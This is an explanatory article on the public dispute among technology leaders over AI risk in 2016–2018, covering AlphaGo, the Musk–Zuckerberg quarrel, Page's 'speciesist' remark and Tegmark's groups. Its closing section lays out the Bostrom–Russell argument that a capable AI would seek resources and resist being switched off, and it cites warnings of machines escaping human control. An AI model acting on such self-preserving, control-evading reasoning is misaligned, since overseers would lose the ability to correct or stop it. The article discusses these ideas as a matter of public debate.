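# The dispute among technology leaders over the risks of AI, 2016–2018

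## Why were technology leaders arguing about AI by 2016?

Between 2016 and 2018 some of the best-known people in technology disagreed in public about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) put humanity in danger. Elon Musk, who ran the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking warned that people might build machines they could not control. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook, called such warnings irresponsible, and many AI researchers thought them premature. Nobody had built the machines in question, and many people on both sides thought them decades away. The argument started then because a technique called deep learning had begun to work much better than the field expected, at about the time that a few scientists and writers were bringing an old worry about intelligent machines to a wide audience.

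Every AI system of 2016 was narrow AI, which does one kind of task, such as playing Go or recognising faces. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be AI that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person. Superintelligence would be AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual abilities. The control problem is how people could keep a system more capable than themselves doing what they want. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept in 2002, according to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of him (Khatchadourian, 2015). Much of the dispute was about how much anyone could infer about AGI and superintelligence from the successes of narrow AI, the only kind that existed.

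### How deep learning revived the field

In 1955 the founders of AI proposed to make machines use language, form abstractions and improve themselves, and they hoped for a significant advance within one summer. But programs that did well in the laboratory proved useless outside it. Funders shunned the field during several "AI winters", and researchers narrowed their ambitions to separate functions such as vision or speech. According to Khatchadourian, this retreat made questions about the consequences of success seem distant or silly to researchers, so outsiders took up those questions.

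For much of this time programmers wrote knowledge and rules into their systems by hand. In machine learning, the program works out the rules from data instead, as the Computer History Museum explains in *AI and Play, Part 2*. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers. Each layer consists of simple units. A unit adds up the numbers from the layer below, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. To train a network to recognise dogs, engineers feed in a labelled photograph, compare the network's answer with the label, and adjust all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this millions of times, without ever writing rules that describe what a dog looks like.

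The idea was decades old, but from about 2010 data became more plentiful, as did cheap video-game processors, which happen to suit this kind of arithmetic. In 2012 a network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto won the yearly ImageNet photo-recognition contest by a wide margin, and other groups soon took up the method. Khatchadourian reports that by late 2015 Google's network misidentified 4.8 per cent of ImageNet pictures in a common test, compared with about 5 per cent for people. Speech recognition and translation improved too.

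Even specialists misjudged the pace of progress. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said it would take at least twenty more years of basic research before a computer could describe the content of an image. A month later Google announced a network that wrote captions such as "Two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top". Poggio told Khatchadourian that the network merely associated objects with words and did not understand the images. He may well have been right, but his forecast had been about describing images.

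Companies had commercial reasons to want this technology. Google was using neural networks to recognize images and speech and to rank search results. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that improving Amazon's book recommendation algorithm by one per cent is worth a lot of money, so each small advance helps to pay for the next. Technology companies bought smaller firms and hired new PhDs so fast that people in the field worried about a shortage of talent in universities.

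Google's most interesting purchase was DeepMind, a London company founded to build general AI. Google bought it in January 2014 (London Review of Books, 2016), reportedly for half a billion dollars. DeepMind had just published a test in which one system learned to play seven Atari video games with no instruction except to raise its score. It beat all previous algorithms in six of them and played three at a superhuman level. The system's range impressed researchers, since IBM's chess program Deep Blue had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov but could not play noughts and crosses. The people at DeepMind were the most open about trying to build general AI, and they were also among the first in industry to ask for precautions. They agreed to the sale on the condition that Google never use DeepMind's work for espionage or defence, and that an ethics board oversee the research as it came closer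 to general AI.

Facebook built its own AI laboratory, which was still new in 2014. Its head, Yann LeCun, had helped to develop one of the main kinds of neural network. By December 2015, Google and Facebook were both trying to teach computers to play the board game Go. Facebook's researchers expected the work to improve the AI behind its social network and prove the technology's value, according to the American Go E-Journal's *Google and Facebook Race to Solve Go* (2015).

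### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

The worry was much older than deep learning. In 1951 the computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote that people should expect machines to take control at some point. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing, later proposed a mechanism, an "intelligence explosion" in which a machine cleverer than people could design a still cleverer one, and so on. AI researchers mostly did not pursue the idea. But Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who was elected president of the field's main professional association in 2007, called a meeting to discuss it at Asilomar in California. The participants were largely sceptical and concluded that near-term concerns deserved the attention. Bart Selman of Cornell University, who helped organise the meeting, described the mood to Khatchadourian as "it's all academic".

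In 2014 better-known people took up the question. On 1 May, while a Hollywood film about a superintelligent computer was in cinemas, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history". Stuart Russell's name mattered because he had co-written the standard AI textbook, while the other three signatories were physicists. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and became a best-seller. His central fear was that an AI able to improve itself could far surpass human intelligence before anyone had solved the control problem.

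On 2 August 2014 Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and added: "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots* (Metz, 2018) treats that comparison as the start of Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg. In December Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". The BBC put the line at the top of its report, *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, but Hawking had been answering a question about the new software that helped him to speak, which used a basic form of AI. In the fuller text on Imperial College London's website, he calls the primitive AI of the day very useful. He feared a machine that could match or surpass people and then redesign itself ever faster, while slow biological evolution held humans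 back.

These statements were very short, and people who worked on the subject full-time thought the public was hearing something cruder than what they meant. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small Californian non-profit concerned with the control problem, tried to correct the record that same month in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence*. He worried that a system would harm people as a side effect of pursuing some goal with every resource it could get, not that it would "wake up" and turn malicious. He expected AGI later than most AI scientists did, but he wanted to start early because making such systems safe might take several decades, so replying that AGI was far off did not refute his argument.

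The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, hosted a meeting of researchers and outsiders in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. The organising committee included people from the industry, among them three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research and Horvitz. The organisers kept the press out so that people could speak freely. Tegmark told Khatchadourian that someone had advised him to put Valium in the drinks to prevent fistfights. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) included sessions on jobs, law and when human-level AI might arrive. Bostrom, Selman, Musk and the Skype founder Jaan Tallinn spoke in another session, titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?"

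Many prominent researchers signed an open letter calling for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It is less clear how much they had agreed to, since a researcher could sign with self-driving cars in mind and give no thought to extinction. Khatchadourian found that most of those who now saw the questions as worth asking were still busy with privacy, unemployment and weapons. Musk took the letter as backing. On 15 January he gave the institute $10 million for research, explaining that leading researchers were saying that AI safety mattered and "I agree with them" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*).

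Musk's gift was enormous by the standards of the field. Muehlhauser's institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford each ran on about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), so the gift equalled about five years of their combined budgets. Most of the money was for technical work, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, which welcomed the news. The institute announced 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep autonomous weapons under human control, which is listed in the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. That headline was fairly typical of press coverage of the subject.

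Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, joined in at the end of January. Answering questions from Reddit users, he said he was concerned about superintelligence. He expected machines to do a lot of useful work in the coming years, and expected the danger to come a few decades after that. Later, during a talk in China, he said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Musk, Hawking and Gates were all far more famous than any AI researcher, but none of them did AI research, as their opponents would often point out.

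### AlphaGo

Until early 2016, the warnings rested mostly on argument. Then the public saw a demonstration of how fast AI could advance, though what it showed was open to dispute.

Go is a game for two players who take turns placing black and white stones on a board, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones. The rules are simple, but there are too many possible games to check them all. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, Conn (2016) puts the number of possible sequences of moves at roughly 35^80 for chess and about 250^150 for Go. The first number has 124 digits and the second has 360. Good players use intuition to pick out the few moves worth considering and to sense who is ahead. Programmers had never managed to write that intuition down as rules.

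DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned a substitute for it. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, describe the steps:

1. DeepMind trained a "policy network" on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the expert's next move 57 per cent of the time. The previous record was 44 per cent.
2. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself. Through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, the team strengthened whatever led to wins, so that the program could go beyond imitation.
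3. From these games of self-play the team trained a "value network", which looks at a position and estimates who will win.
4. In a real game AlphaGo combined both networks with a search method called Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations. The policy network limited the search to a few promising moves. The value network judged the positions that came up, so the program did not have to follow every line to the end. AlphaGo then chose the move that had done best in these simulations.

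Deep Blue had examined thousands of times more positions in its chess games than AlphaGo did in Go. AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other Go programs. In October 2015, in a private match in London, it beat the European champion Fan Hui five games to none, the first time a program had beaten a professional player. DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, along with a paper in the journal *Nature*.

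DeepMind said that experts had thought a computer was at least ten years away from beating a top Go player. A forecast published beforehand supports this claim, though the company had reason to make its achievement sound surprising. Oremus (2016), in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*, cites a Wired article of May 2014 in which the makers of what was then the best Go program guessed that beating a top player would take ten years. Wired warned that even this might be too optimistic. Francesca Rossi, an AI scientist at IBM, told Conn that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

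LeCun's case is more striking, because his own laboratory was working on the problem. Metz reports that two weeks before the announcement, LeCun said such a machine was unlikely to exist. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui three months before that. Just before Google published, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's researchers were "getting close" at Go, as The Next Web reported in *Google trumps Facebook in building AI that can win at Go* (2016). If the head of a rival laboratory could not tell what had already happened in London, outsiders probably could not have expected much warning of a bigger advance.

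Russell could not yet say whether the result ranked with Kasparov's defeat, because Fan Hui, though an excellent player, was well below the best in the world. AlphaGo then played Lee Sedol, the leading player of the previous decade, in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016 for a prize of $1 million. Lee had said he was confident of winning, but he lost the first three games. In the second, AlphaGo made moves that surprised the expert commentators. Lee won the fourth after a brilliant 78th move, to which AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and then lost a close fifth game after 280 moves. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, recorded the final score as 4–1. The win came twenty-two months into the ten years it had been expected to take.

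People drew opposite conclusions from AlphaGo. Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player* (2016) concluded that the program combined known methods with superb engineering but contained no really new insight. During the match, LeCun asked how much it had learned for itself and how much it owed to records of human games. Oremus pointed out that Go players see the whole board and know exactly what counts as winning, which is seldom true in life. Google's post after the match, *What we learned in Seoul with AlphaGo*, also said that a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities was "a long way" off. Yet according to Metz, many researchers, including DeepMind's leaders, believed that self-learning like AlphaGo's offered a path to superintelligence.

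The sceptical points look right about AGI, since a program can practise Go against itself as often as its owners can pay for, and few other tasks allow that. But they don't excuse the forecasts, and if anything they make the failure look worse. If AlphaGo needed no new idea, the experts already had the methods it used and were still wrong by eight years. Money is probably part of the explanation, since the forecasters of 2014 had not expected a company like Google to devote its computers to the problem. By 2016 several such companies were devoting theirs to AI in general.

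Musk argued with Zuckerberg and LeCun about the risks of AI at a private dinner in November 2014, and neither side changed its position. In December 2015 he helped found OpenAI, an AI laboratory. After DeepMind's program beat a master Go player, Musk congratulated the company on Twitter and said many experts had thought the result was ten years away, according to *Google artificial intelligence beats master Go player* (RCR Wireless News, 2016). From 2016 the three men and others continued the argument in public.

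## Who disagreed with whom in public?

The best-remembered exchange, between Musk and Zuckerberg, lasted three days in July 2017 and consisted of a few sentences from each man. Musk appeared to fear AI and Zuckerberg to like it, but many other technology leaders agreed with neither. Musk also had a stranger argument with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, about whether it would be wrong for machines to replace humanity.

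### The quarrel between Musk and Zuckerberg

The disagreement between Musk and Zuckerberg began in private, at a dinner at Zuckerberg's home in Palo Alto on 19 November 2014. Two researchers from Facebook's AI laboratory and two other executives were also there. The Facebook side tried to talk Musk out of his fears and failed. "I genuinely believe this is dangerous," Musk said, according to LeCun, who was one of the guests. Metz first reported the dinner in June 2018, and neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would discuss it with him in any detail. The only witness on record is therefore an employee of Zuckerberg's who disagreed with Musk, and the published account contains little about either man's reasons. A few weeks after the dinner, Musk phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars. The call may have made his alarm harder to take seriously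 at Facebook, although a person can fear superintelligence and still want narrow AI.

On 3 January 2016, Zuckerberg announced that he would spend the year building a simple AI to run his house. Replying to comments on the post, he wrote that some people "fear-monger about how AI is a huge danger". That seemed "far-fetched" to him, and much less likely than disasters from disease or violence, as Smith reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is Making His Own Personal AI Helper* (2016). When one follower told him not to accidentally create Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, he replied that he would be careful.

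Zuckerberg also discussed AI in an interview with Mathias Döpfner, the head of the German publisher Axel Springer. The two met in Berlin in late February, according to WTKR's *Mark Zuckerberg 'very concerned' about ISIS threats* (2016), and the newspaper Welt am Sonntag published the interview on 28 February. Zuckerberg said machines serve people by default and should continue to "unless we really mess something up". Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg* adds that he thought Musk's reaction a little hysterical. He also said chess computers play well because people designed them to, not because they just learned it.

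Zuckerberg's chess example was badly timed because it came a month after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, which owed much of its strength to games against itself. Musk could have accepted Zuckerberg's larger claim word for word, since he was also warning that people might mess something up. They disagreed about how easily that could happen, and Zuckerberg gave no reason to think it would be hard.

Musk made a much longer case on 15 July 2017, at a meeting of the National Governors Association. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs. Musk expected robots to do everything better than people, but he first described what he saw as a greater danger. He said that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food had harmed some people within society, whereas AI was "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". The danger seemed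 so "ethereal", he said, that people would not know how to react until they saw "robots going down the street killing people". He told the governors that he had seen the most advanced AI, a claim they could not check, and asked them to regulate the technology before anything went wrong. These remarks come from e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'*, described him as "unusually subdued".

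Eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, Zuckerberg took questions on a live Facebook broadcast. According to Clifford, in *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg*, he read one out from a viewer who had seen a recent interview in which Musk called AI his largest fear, and who wanted Zuckerberg's thoughts. Zuckerberg answered that he did not understand "naysayers" who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and he called this negative and "pretty irresponsible". He named nobody in his answer, but he had just read the question aloud and must have expected viewers to know he meant Musk.

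Zuckerberg meant "irresponsible" as a moral charge. He said that anyone who argues against AI is arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnosis, and that he did not see how people could do that "in good conscience" (the fullest account is in the Los Angeles Times' *Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg clash over the future of artificial intelligence*). If fear delays a technology that saves lives, more people die. But Musk wasn't arguing against AI. Tesla used it in its cars, and he had asked the governors for oversight, not a ban. *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up 'Doomsday Scenarios'* (Lui, 2017) also quotes Zuckerberg as saying that you must be "careful about what you build", which brings his position somewhat closer to Musk's.

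Early on Tuesday 25 July, Musk replied on Twitter under a link to a story about the broadcast: "I've talked to Mark about this. His understanding of the subject is limited." He may have had in mind the dinner in Palo Alto, which his readers knew nothing about. One user suggested that he win over the sceptics with strong arguments in a well-written blog post. Musk answered, "Movie on the subject coming soon…", as Samuelson reported in *Elon Musk Just Dissed Mark Zuckerberg's Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017) said the debate had "turned personal".

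That evening Zuckerberg posted on Facebook about AI again (*Zuckerberg Facebook post about Congrats to FB Team for Best Paper Award*, 2017). He congratulated his researchers on a prize from a leading computer-vision conference and said he was hopeful about deep learning in health care and self-driving cars. He did not mention Musk's tweet. Vanian (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk's View of Artificial Intelligence… Again*, took the prize as a hint that Zuckerberg's understanding was better than "limited". The timing makes that plausible, but the award alone could explain the post. Pedro Domingos, a professor of machine learning at the University of Washington, questioned Musk's own understanding. He said that he and others had tried to teach Musk the difference between real and imaginary dangers, but "apparently none of it has made a dent".

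Zuckerberg and Musk had not answered each other's arguments. Zuckerberg was defending narrow AI, such as driver assistance and medical diagnosis, while Musk was talking about machines that would outdo people at everything, so both could have been right.

Zuckerberg addressed the risks of AI again on 10 April 2018, when he appeared before the US Senate after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. He proposed AI several times as a solution to Facebook's problems, for example to find and remove harmful posts. Gary Peters, a senator from Michigan, then asked him about the risks of AI and the need for transparency. Zuckerberg replied that many AI systems "make decisions in ways that people do not really understand", according to Congress's published record of the hearing. He said he did not want to end up with such systems in ten or twenty years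 and called research on the problem extremely important.

Metz included Zuckerberg's admission in his account of the feud, just before observing that Musk's critics seemed to be moving towards Musk's position. That observation goes too far on superintelligence. Peters was concerned with privacy and discrimination, which are present harms, and Zuckerberg said nothing about machines that escape control. But the admission weakens what Zuckerberg had told Döpfner two years earlier, because people who can't tell how a system reaches its decisions may not notice that they have messed something up.

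Mark Zuckerberg was still optimistic about AI in 2025, when his company, by then renamed Meta, had set out to build superintelligence. In a manifesto that year, he called himself "extremely optimistic" that it would help humanity. Transformer's *Does Zuck believe in superintelligence?* expressed doubt that he meant what other people mean by "superintelligence".

### Page, Musk and the successors of humanity

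Zuckerberg expected machines to keep serving humans, while Larry Page, who ran Google and then its parent company Alphabet, apparently did not think they had to.

The best eyewitness account is in *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, the physicist who led the 2015 Puerto Rico meeting. Tegmark writes that Musk and Page argued at a party that Musk and his wife gave in Napa Valley on 18 July 2015, and that they went on into the small hours while a growing circle of guests listened. Page held that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in the evolution of the cosmos, and that the outcome will almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free and do not try to stop or enslave them. He argued that life should spread through the galaxy and can do so only in digital form. He worried that fear of AI would delay this, or that armies would take over the technology. Musk kept asking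 how Page could be so confident that digital life would not destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk a "speciesist", meaning someone who thinks a form of life is inferior because it is made of silicon rather than carbon.

Musk has told the story himself, but the date varies. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), which relies heavily on interviews with Musk, sets the scene at Musk's birthday party in 2013. In the book, Page asks why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would only be the next stage of evolution, and Musk replies that he is pro-human. On 28 April 2026, Musk told the story under oath in a federal court in Oakland and dated it to 2015. He testified that Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia and had called him a "specieist" when he raised the risks. "The reason OpenAI exists is because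 Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told the jury, as Roytburg reported in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (2026).

Page and Musk were friends and may well have had this argument more than once, which would explain the different dates. The date matters to what Musk said about OpenAI, because emails disclosed in the litigation show Sam Altman, its other main founder, proposing an AI project to Musk in May 2015. An argument that July could have made Musk keener, but it can't have been the source of the idea.

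Musk also had a motive for telling it this way in 2026. He was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for more than $150 billion, claiming that OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, and the insult gives that mission a memorable origin. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had merely lost a power struggle and now ran a competing company, xAI. Tegmark's version is better evidence because he published it nine years before the trial, but his institute had received $10 million from Musk, so he was not neutral either. Page does not appear to have given his own account, so his reasons are known only from Musk's and Tegmark's recollections.

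Page and Musk's conversation mixed a disagreement about facts with one about morality. Page was confident that free digital minds would turn out well, and Musk saw no grounds for that confidence. The moral disagreement arises only if Page was right about the facts. It concerns whether it would be wrong to prefer human beings to digital successors who would think, feel and live good lives.

The word "speciesist" comes from animal ethics, where philosophers modelled it on "racist" to describe people who discount an animal's suffering merely because the animal is not human. The charge has some force against anyone who would rank a conscious machine below a person purely because of what it is made of, but it doesn't answer Musk's factual worry. Someone who doesn't care what a mind is made of could still fear successors that feel nothing or care about nothing worthwhile. People alive now could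 also object to being replaced, however admirable the replacement.

Musk objected even to a benign superintelligence. At a conference in California, AFP recalled, he had said it would leave people so far beneath it that they would be "like a house cat", and that he didn't love the idea. In January 2017 he sat on a panel of nine at Asilomar, at a private meeting of AI researchers that Tegmark's institute had organised. When a moderator asked each panellist whether superintelligence was possible, those before Musk said yes. Musk said "No", and the room laughed because everybody knew he thought it was. When someone asked how society could best live alongside superintelligence, he proposed a direct connection between brains and computers. A few months later he unveiled Neuralink, a company with $100 million in funding that aimed to build one.

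### The leaders in between

Bill Gates's statements about AI risk changed little between 2015 and 2017, although he seemed to change sides. On 28 January 2015 he voiced concern to Reddit users in one small remark during a long session. Emerj's *Bill Gates on Artificial Intelligence* describes that remark as a tipping point for public attention to his concerns. In March 2016 a Reddit user asked him whether he agreed with Musk and Hawking that AI threatened human existence and needed regulation. Gates said he shared their view that "when a few people control a platform with extreme intelligence" there are dangers of power "and eventually control", as Hutt reported in *Bill Gates on Reddit* (2016). This is mostly a worry about who owns the technology, whereas Musk and Hawking were better known for worrying that nobody would be able to control it.

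In an interview in September 2017, Gates said that people didn't need to think the control problem was imminent, and that he and Musk disagreed about this. He added that people should not "blithely ignore" the possibility that the problem would eventually emerge (VentureBeat, *Bill Gates and Satya Nadella disagree with Elon Musk*, 2017). This was consistent with his view in 2015, when he had put the danger a few decades away. By 2017 Musk was using much more alarming language, and Gates distanced himself somewhat from him. In August 2026 Gates warned of mass job losses unless somebody acted, and he proposed a tax on the use of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

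Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, took part in the same 2017 interview and was more hopeful. He said that people make many design decisions even in a system that learns for itself, and that they can be accountable for them. "Control is a choice," he said. "We should try to keep that control." Two days after VentureBeat's report, he again played down Musk's fears at an event in New York. A few weeks earlier, Musk had said that a race for AI could lead to a third world war. eWeek's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Downplays Elon Musk's Worries About AI* (2017) pointed out that Nadella ran a corporation with heavy investments in AI. His principle is a good one for the systems Microsoft was selling at the time, but applying it to superintelligence assumes that people would still have the choice, which is what those who warned about it were questioning.

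Google's leaders held nearly the full range of views on AI risk. Eric Schmidt, who chaired Alphabet until January 2018, criticized Musk most bluntly. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2018, he said that Musk was "exactly wrong" and did not understand how much smarter the technology would make every human being. Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, was more careful. In Alphabet's founders' letter of April 2018, he called the revival of AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime, but wrote that people were raising legitimate questions about jobs, fairness, manipulation and safety. His examples of safety worries ranged from the sentient machines of science fiction to the testing of self-driving cars, and he did not say how seriously he took the possibility of sentient machines.

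Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in January 2018 that AI was more profound than electricity or fire. He said people had learned to use fire for their benefit but had also had to overcome its downsides. In December he told the Washington Post that fears about harmful uses of AI were "very legitimate". He took no position on superintelligence in these remarks, and may not have wanted to.

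Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, called AI and big data a threat to human beings at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018, largely because of the jobs they would destroy. He was more optimistic by August 2019, when he shared a stage with Musk in Shanghai. Ma said that he looked forward to shorter working weeks and did not consider AI a threat, and Musk replied that those sounded like famous last words.

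Demis Hassabis of DeepMind publicly disagreed with both sides. In 2018 he told Metz that he found both Musk's and Zuckerberg's views extreme. He thought the threat had not arrived, but that people should use "the downtime, when things are calm" to prepare for serious trouble in the decades to come. He held a middle position only on urgency. Like Zuckerberg, he saw no present cause for panic. But he was trying to build general AI and thought that methods like AlphaGo's might lead to superintelligence, so he agreed with Musk that such machines were possible. His position also suited his job, since it allowed the research to continue. He has since sounded more anxious. In February 2025 he said that the more AI development becomes a race, the harder it is to keep the technology safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

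| Person | Role in 2016–2018 | Position | Dated statement | Any later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Head of Tesla and SpaceX; co-founder of OpenAI | Warned of catastrophe | July 2017: AI is a "fundamental risk" to civilisation | Still warning in April 2026, while running his own AI company |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Facebook | Optimist | July 2017: doomsday talk is "pretty irresponsible" | Little; "extremely optimistic" about superintelligence in 2025 |
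| Bill Gates | Co-founder of Microsoft; philanthropist | Concerned about the long term, against panic | September 2017: the control problem is not imminent | Mainly a shift of emphasis; warned of mass job losses in August 2026 |
| Satya Nadella | Chief executive of Microsoft | Optimist | September 2017: "Control is a choice" | None evident |
| Larry Page | Chief executive of Alphabet | Welcomed digital successors, by others' accounts | July 2015, as Tegmark tells it: Musk is a "speciesist" | Unknown |
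| Sergey Brin | President of Alphabet | Hopeful, with stated concerns | April 2018: questions about AI's effects are legitimate | None evident |
| Eric Schmidt | Chairman of Alphabet until January 2018 | Optimist | May 2018: Musk is "exactly wrong" | Large; in May 2023 he warned that AI could harm or kill very many people |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Google | Hopeful, with stated concerns | January 2018: AI is more profound than fire | More open about harmful uses by December 2018 |
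| Jack Ma | Chairman of Alibaba | Worried about jobs | January 2018: AI is a threat to human beings | More hopeful by August 2019 |
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of DeepMind | Prepare early, without alarm | June 2018: Musk and Zuckerberg are both extreme | More worried about racing by February 2025 |

### Tegmark's four groups

In *Life 3.0* Tegmark tried to sort the people in the debate by when, if ever, they expected machines to surpass people at everything, and whether they thought that would be good. "Digital utopians", of whom Page is his leading example, expect it this century and are sure it will be good. "Techno-sceptics", among whom he counts the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks, think building such machines is so hard that it will take hundreds of years, so they see no point in worrying now. The "beneficial-AI movement", to which Tegmark belongs, thinks it could well happen this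 century and that a good outcome will take hard work. "Luddites" are certain that the outcome would be bad.

People dismissed the warnings for opposite reasons, a difference that the Musk–Zuckerberg quarrel obscured. Page expected superintelligence and welcomed it, while Brooks did not think there was anything to discuss. In March 2018, at a conference that Amazon's Jeff Bezos held in Palm Springs, the writer Sam Harris argued that an arms race might leave researchers too little time to make superintelligence safe. "This is something you have made up," Brooks told him, according to a recording that Metz's newspaper obtained.

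Zuckerberg does not fit well into Tegmark's categories, which limits their use in describing this dispute. He called the danger far-fetched, as a techno-sceptic would, but his main argument was that machines serve people by default, which does not depend on when superhuman AI might arrive. He shared the utopians' optimism, but he wanted safer cars and better medicine and showed no interest in digital successors. Nadella and Schmidt are hard to place for similar reasons. All three were optimistic about the AI their companies were building, while Tegmark's questions are about a kind of AI that nobody had built.

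Tegmark's scheme has no place for Ma's position in 2018, or for anyone whose main concern was jobs, bias or privacy. It would put someone who thought superintelligence was impossible, but believed that AI was doing serious damage, in the same group as people who saw no problem. Tegmark's names for the groups also favour his own, because few people would choose to call themselves utopians or Luddites and hardly anyone opposes beneficial AI.

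The beneficial-AI group is also flawed as a category, because it includes people who disagreed with one another. Gates's answers place him in the group, but he made a point of disagreeing with Musk in public. Hassabis also belongs to it, and he thought Musk extreme. Both Hassabis and Musk believed that superintelligence was possible and that people should prepare for it, but Tegmark's questions don't cover how soon to act or whom to trust with the work. Musk helped found OpenAI largely because he did not want Google, which owned Hassabis's laboratory, to control advanced AI.

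## What did those who warned think would go wrong?

Musk feared what Google might do with advanced AI, but his best-known warnings were about machines that nobody controlled. He often mixed the two fears, and his slogans made them harder to tell apart. In March 2018 he told an audience at the South by Southwest festival in Austin that "AI is far more dangerous than nukes", as Eurasia Review reported in *Elon Musk Warns 'AI Is Far More Dangerous Than Nukes'*. He was arguing for regulation, because nobody would let people build nuclear warheads as they pleased. But a warhead does nothing until somebody decides to use it, so the comparison fits his fear of how people would use AI much better than his fear of AI acting by itself.

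Those who warned about AI in 2016–2018 made three separate claims: that people could lose control of a very capable system, that AI might improve faster than people could take precautions, and that one company or state might gain decisive power by owning the most advanced AI. Musk, Hawking and Altman each made all three.

| Person | Loss of control | Speed | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|
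| Elon Musk | April 2018: superintelligence could destroy people as road builders destroy an anthill | March 2018: AI is improving exponentially | April 2018: one company or small group could take over the world |
| Stephen Hawking | October 2016: AI could develop a will that conflicts with ours | November 2017: someone will design AI that improves and copies itself | October 2016: AI could give the few new ways to oppress the many |
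| Sam Altman | December 2017: people and AI will come into conflict if both want to be the dominant species | December 2017: superhuman AI will probably come sooner than most people think | 2016: an outsider would ask why a few people get to decide |

They disagreed about what else to warn about. At SXSW, Musk said that lost jobs and better weapons were not a "species-level risk". Hawking included both among his worries. In December 2016 he wrote in the Guardian that AI would probably destroy jobs "deep into the middle classes", according to Domain-b's *Stephen Hawking again warns against AI, says it could replace humans* (2017).

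### How people could lose control

The fullest argument came from Bostrom and Russell. It has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People could one day build a system far better than they are at predicting, planning and finding the means to an end.
2. The system would pursue the goal it was given. Greater intelligence would not replace a bad goal with a good one.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that keeps running and has plenty of resources. A capable system would therefore have a reason to seek resources and to stop people from switching it off.
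4. Nobody knows how to write down a goal that covers everything people care about, and a system that pursues an incomplete goal hard enough will sacrifice whatever the goal leaves out.
5. A slightly wrong goal could therefore be disastrous in a very capable system, and people might have no chance to correct it.

Hawking defended the opening premise in a speech on 19 October 2016, at the launch of a £10 million research centre in Cambridge. He saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, so he concluded that computers can in theory match human intelligence and exceed it. His reasoning supports the possibility of superintelligence but does not indicate when it might arrive. The full speech is in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*.

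Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on one island. He called this the "orthogonality thesis". He used "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means. This was his reply to the common objection that a truly intelligent being would notice that such a goal was pointless. Even if there are moral facts that a fully rational being would grasp, a machine could plan superbly without grasping them. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't predict that AI will have bad goals, but it gives no reason to assume that clever machines will be wise.

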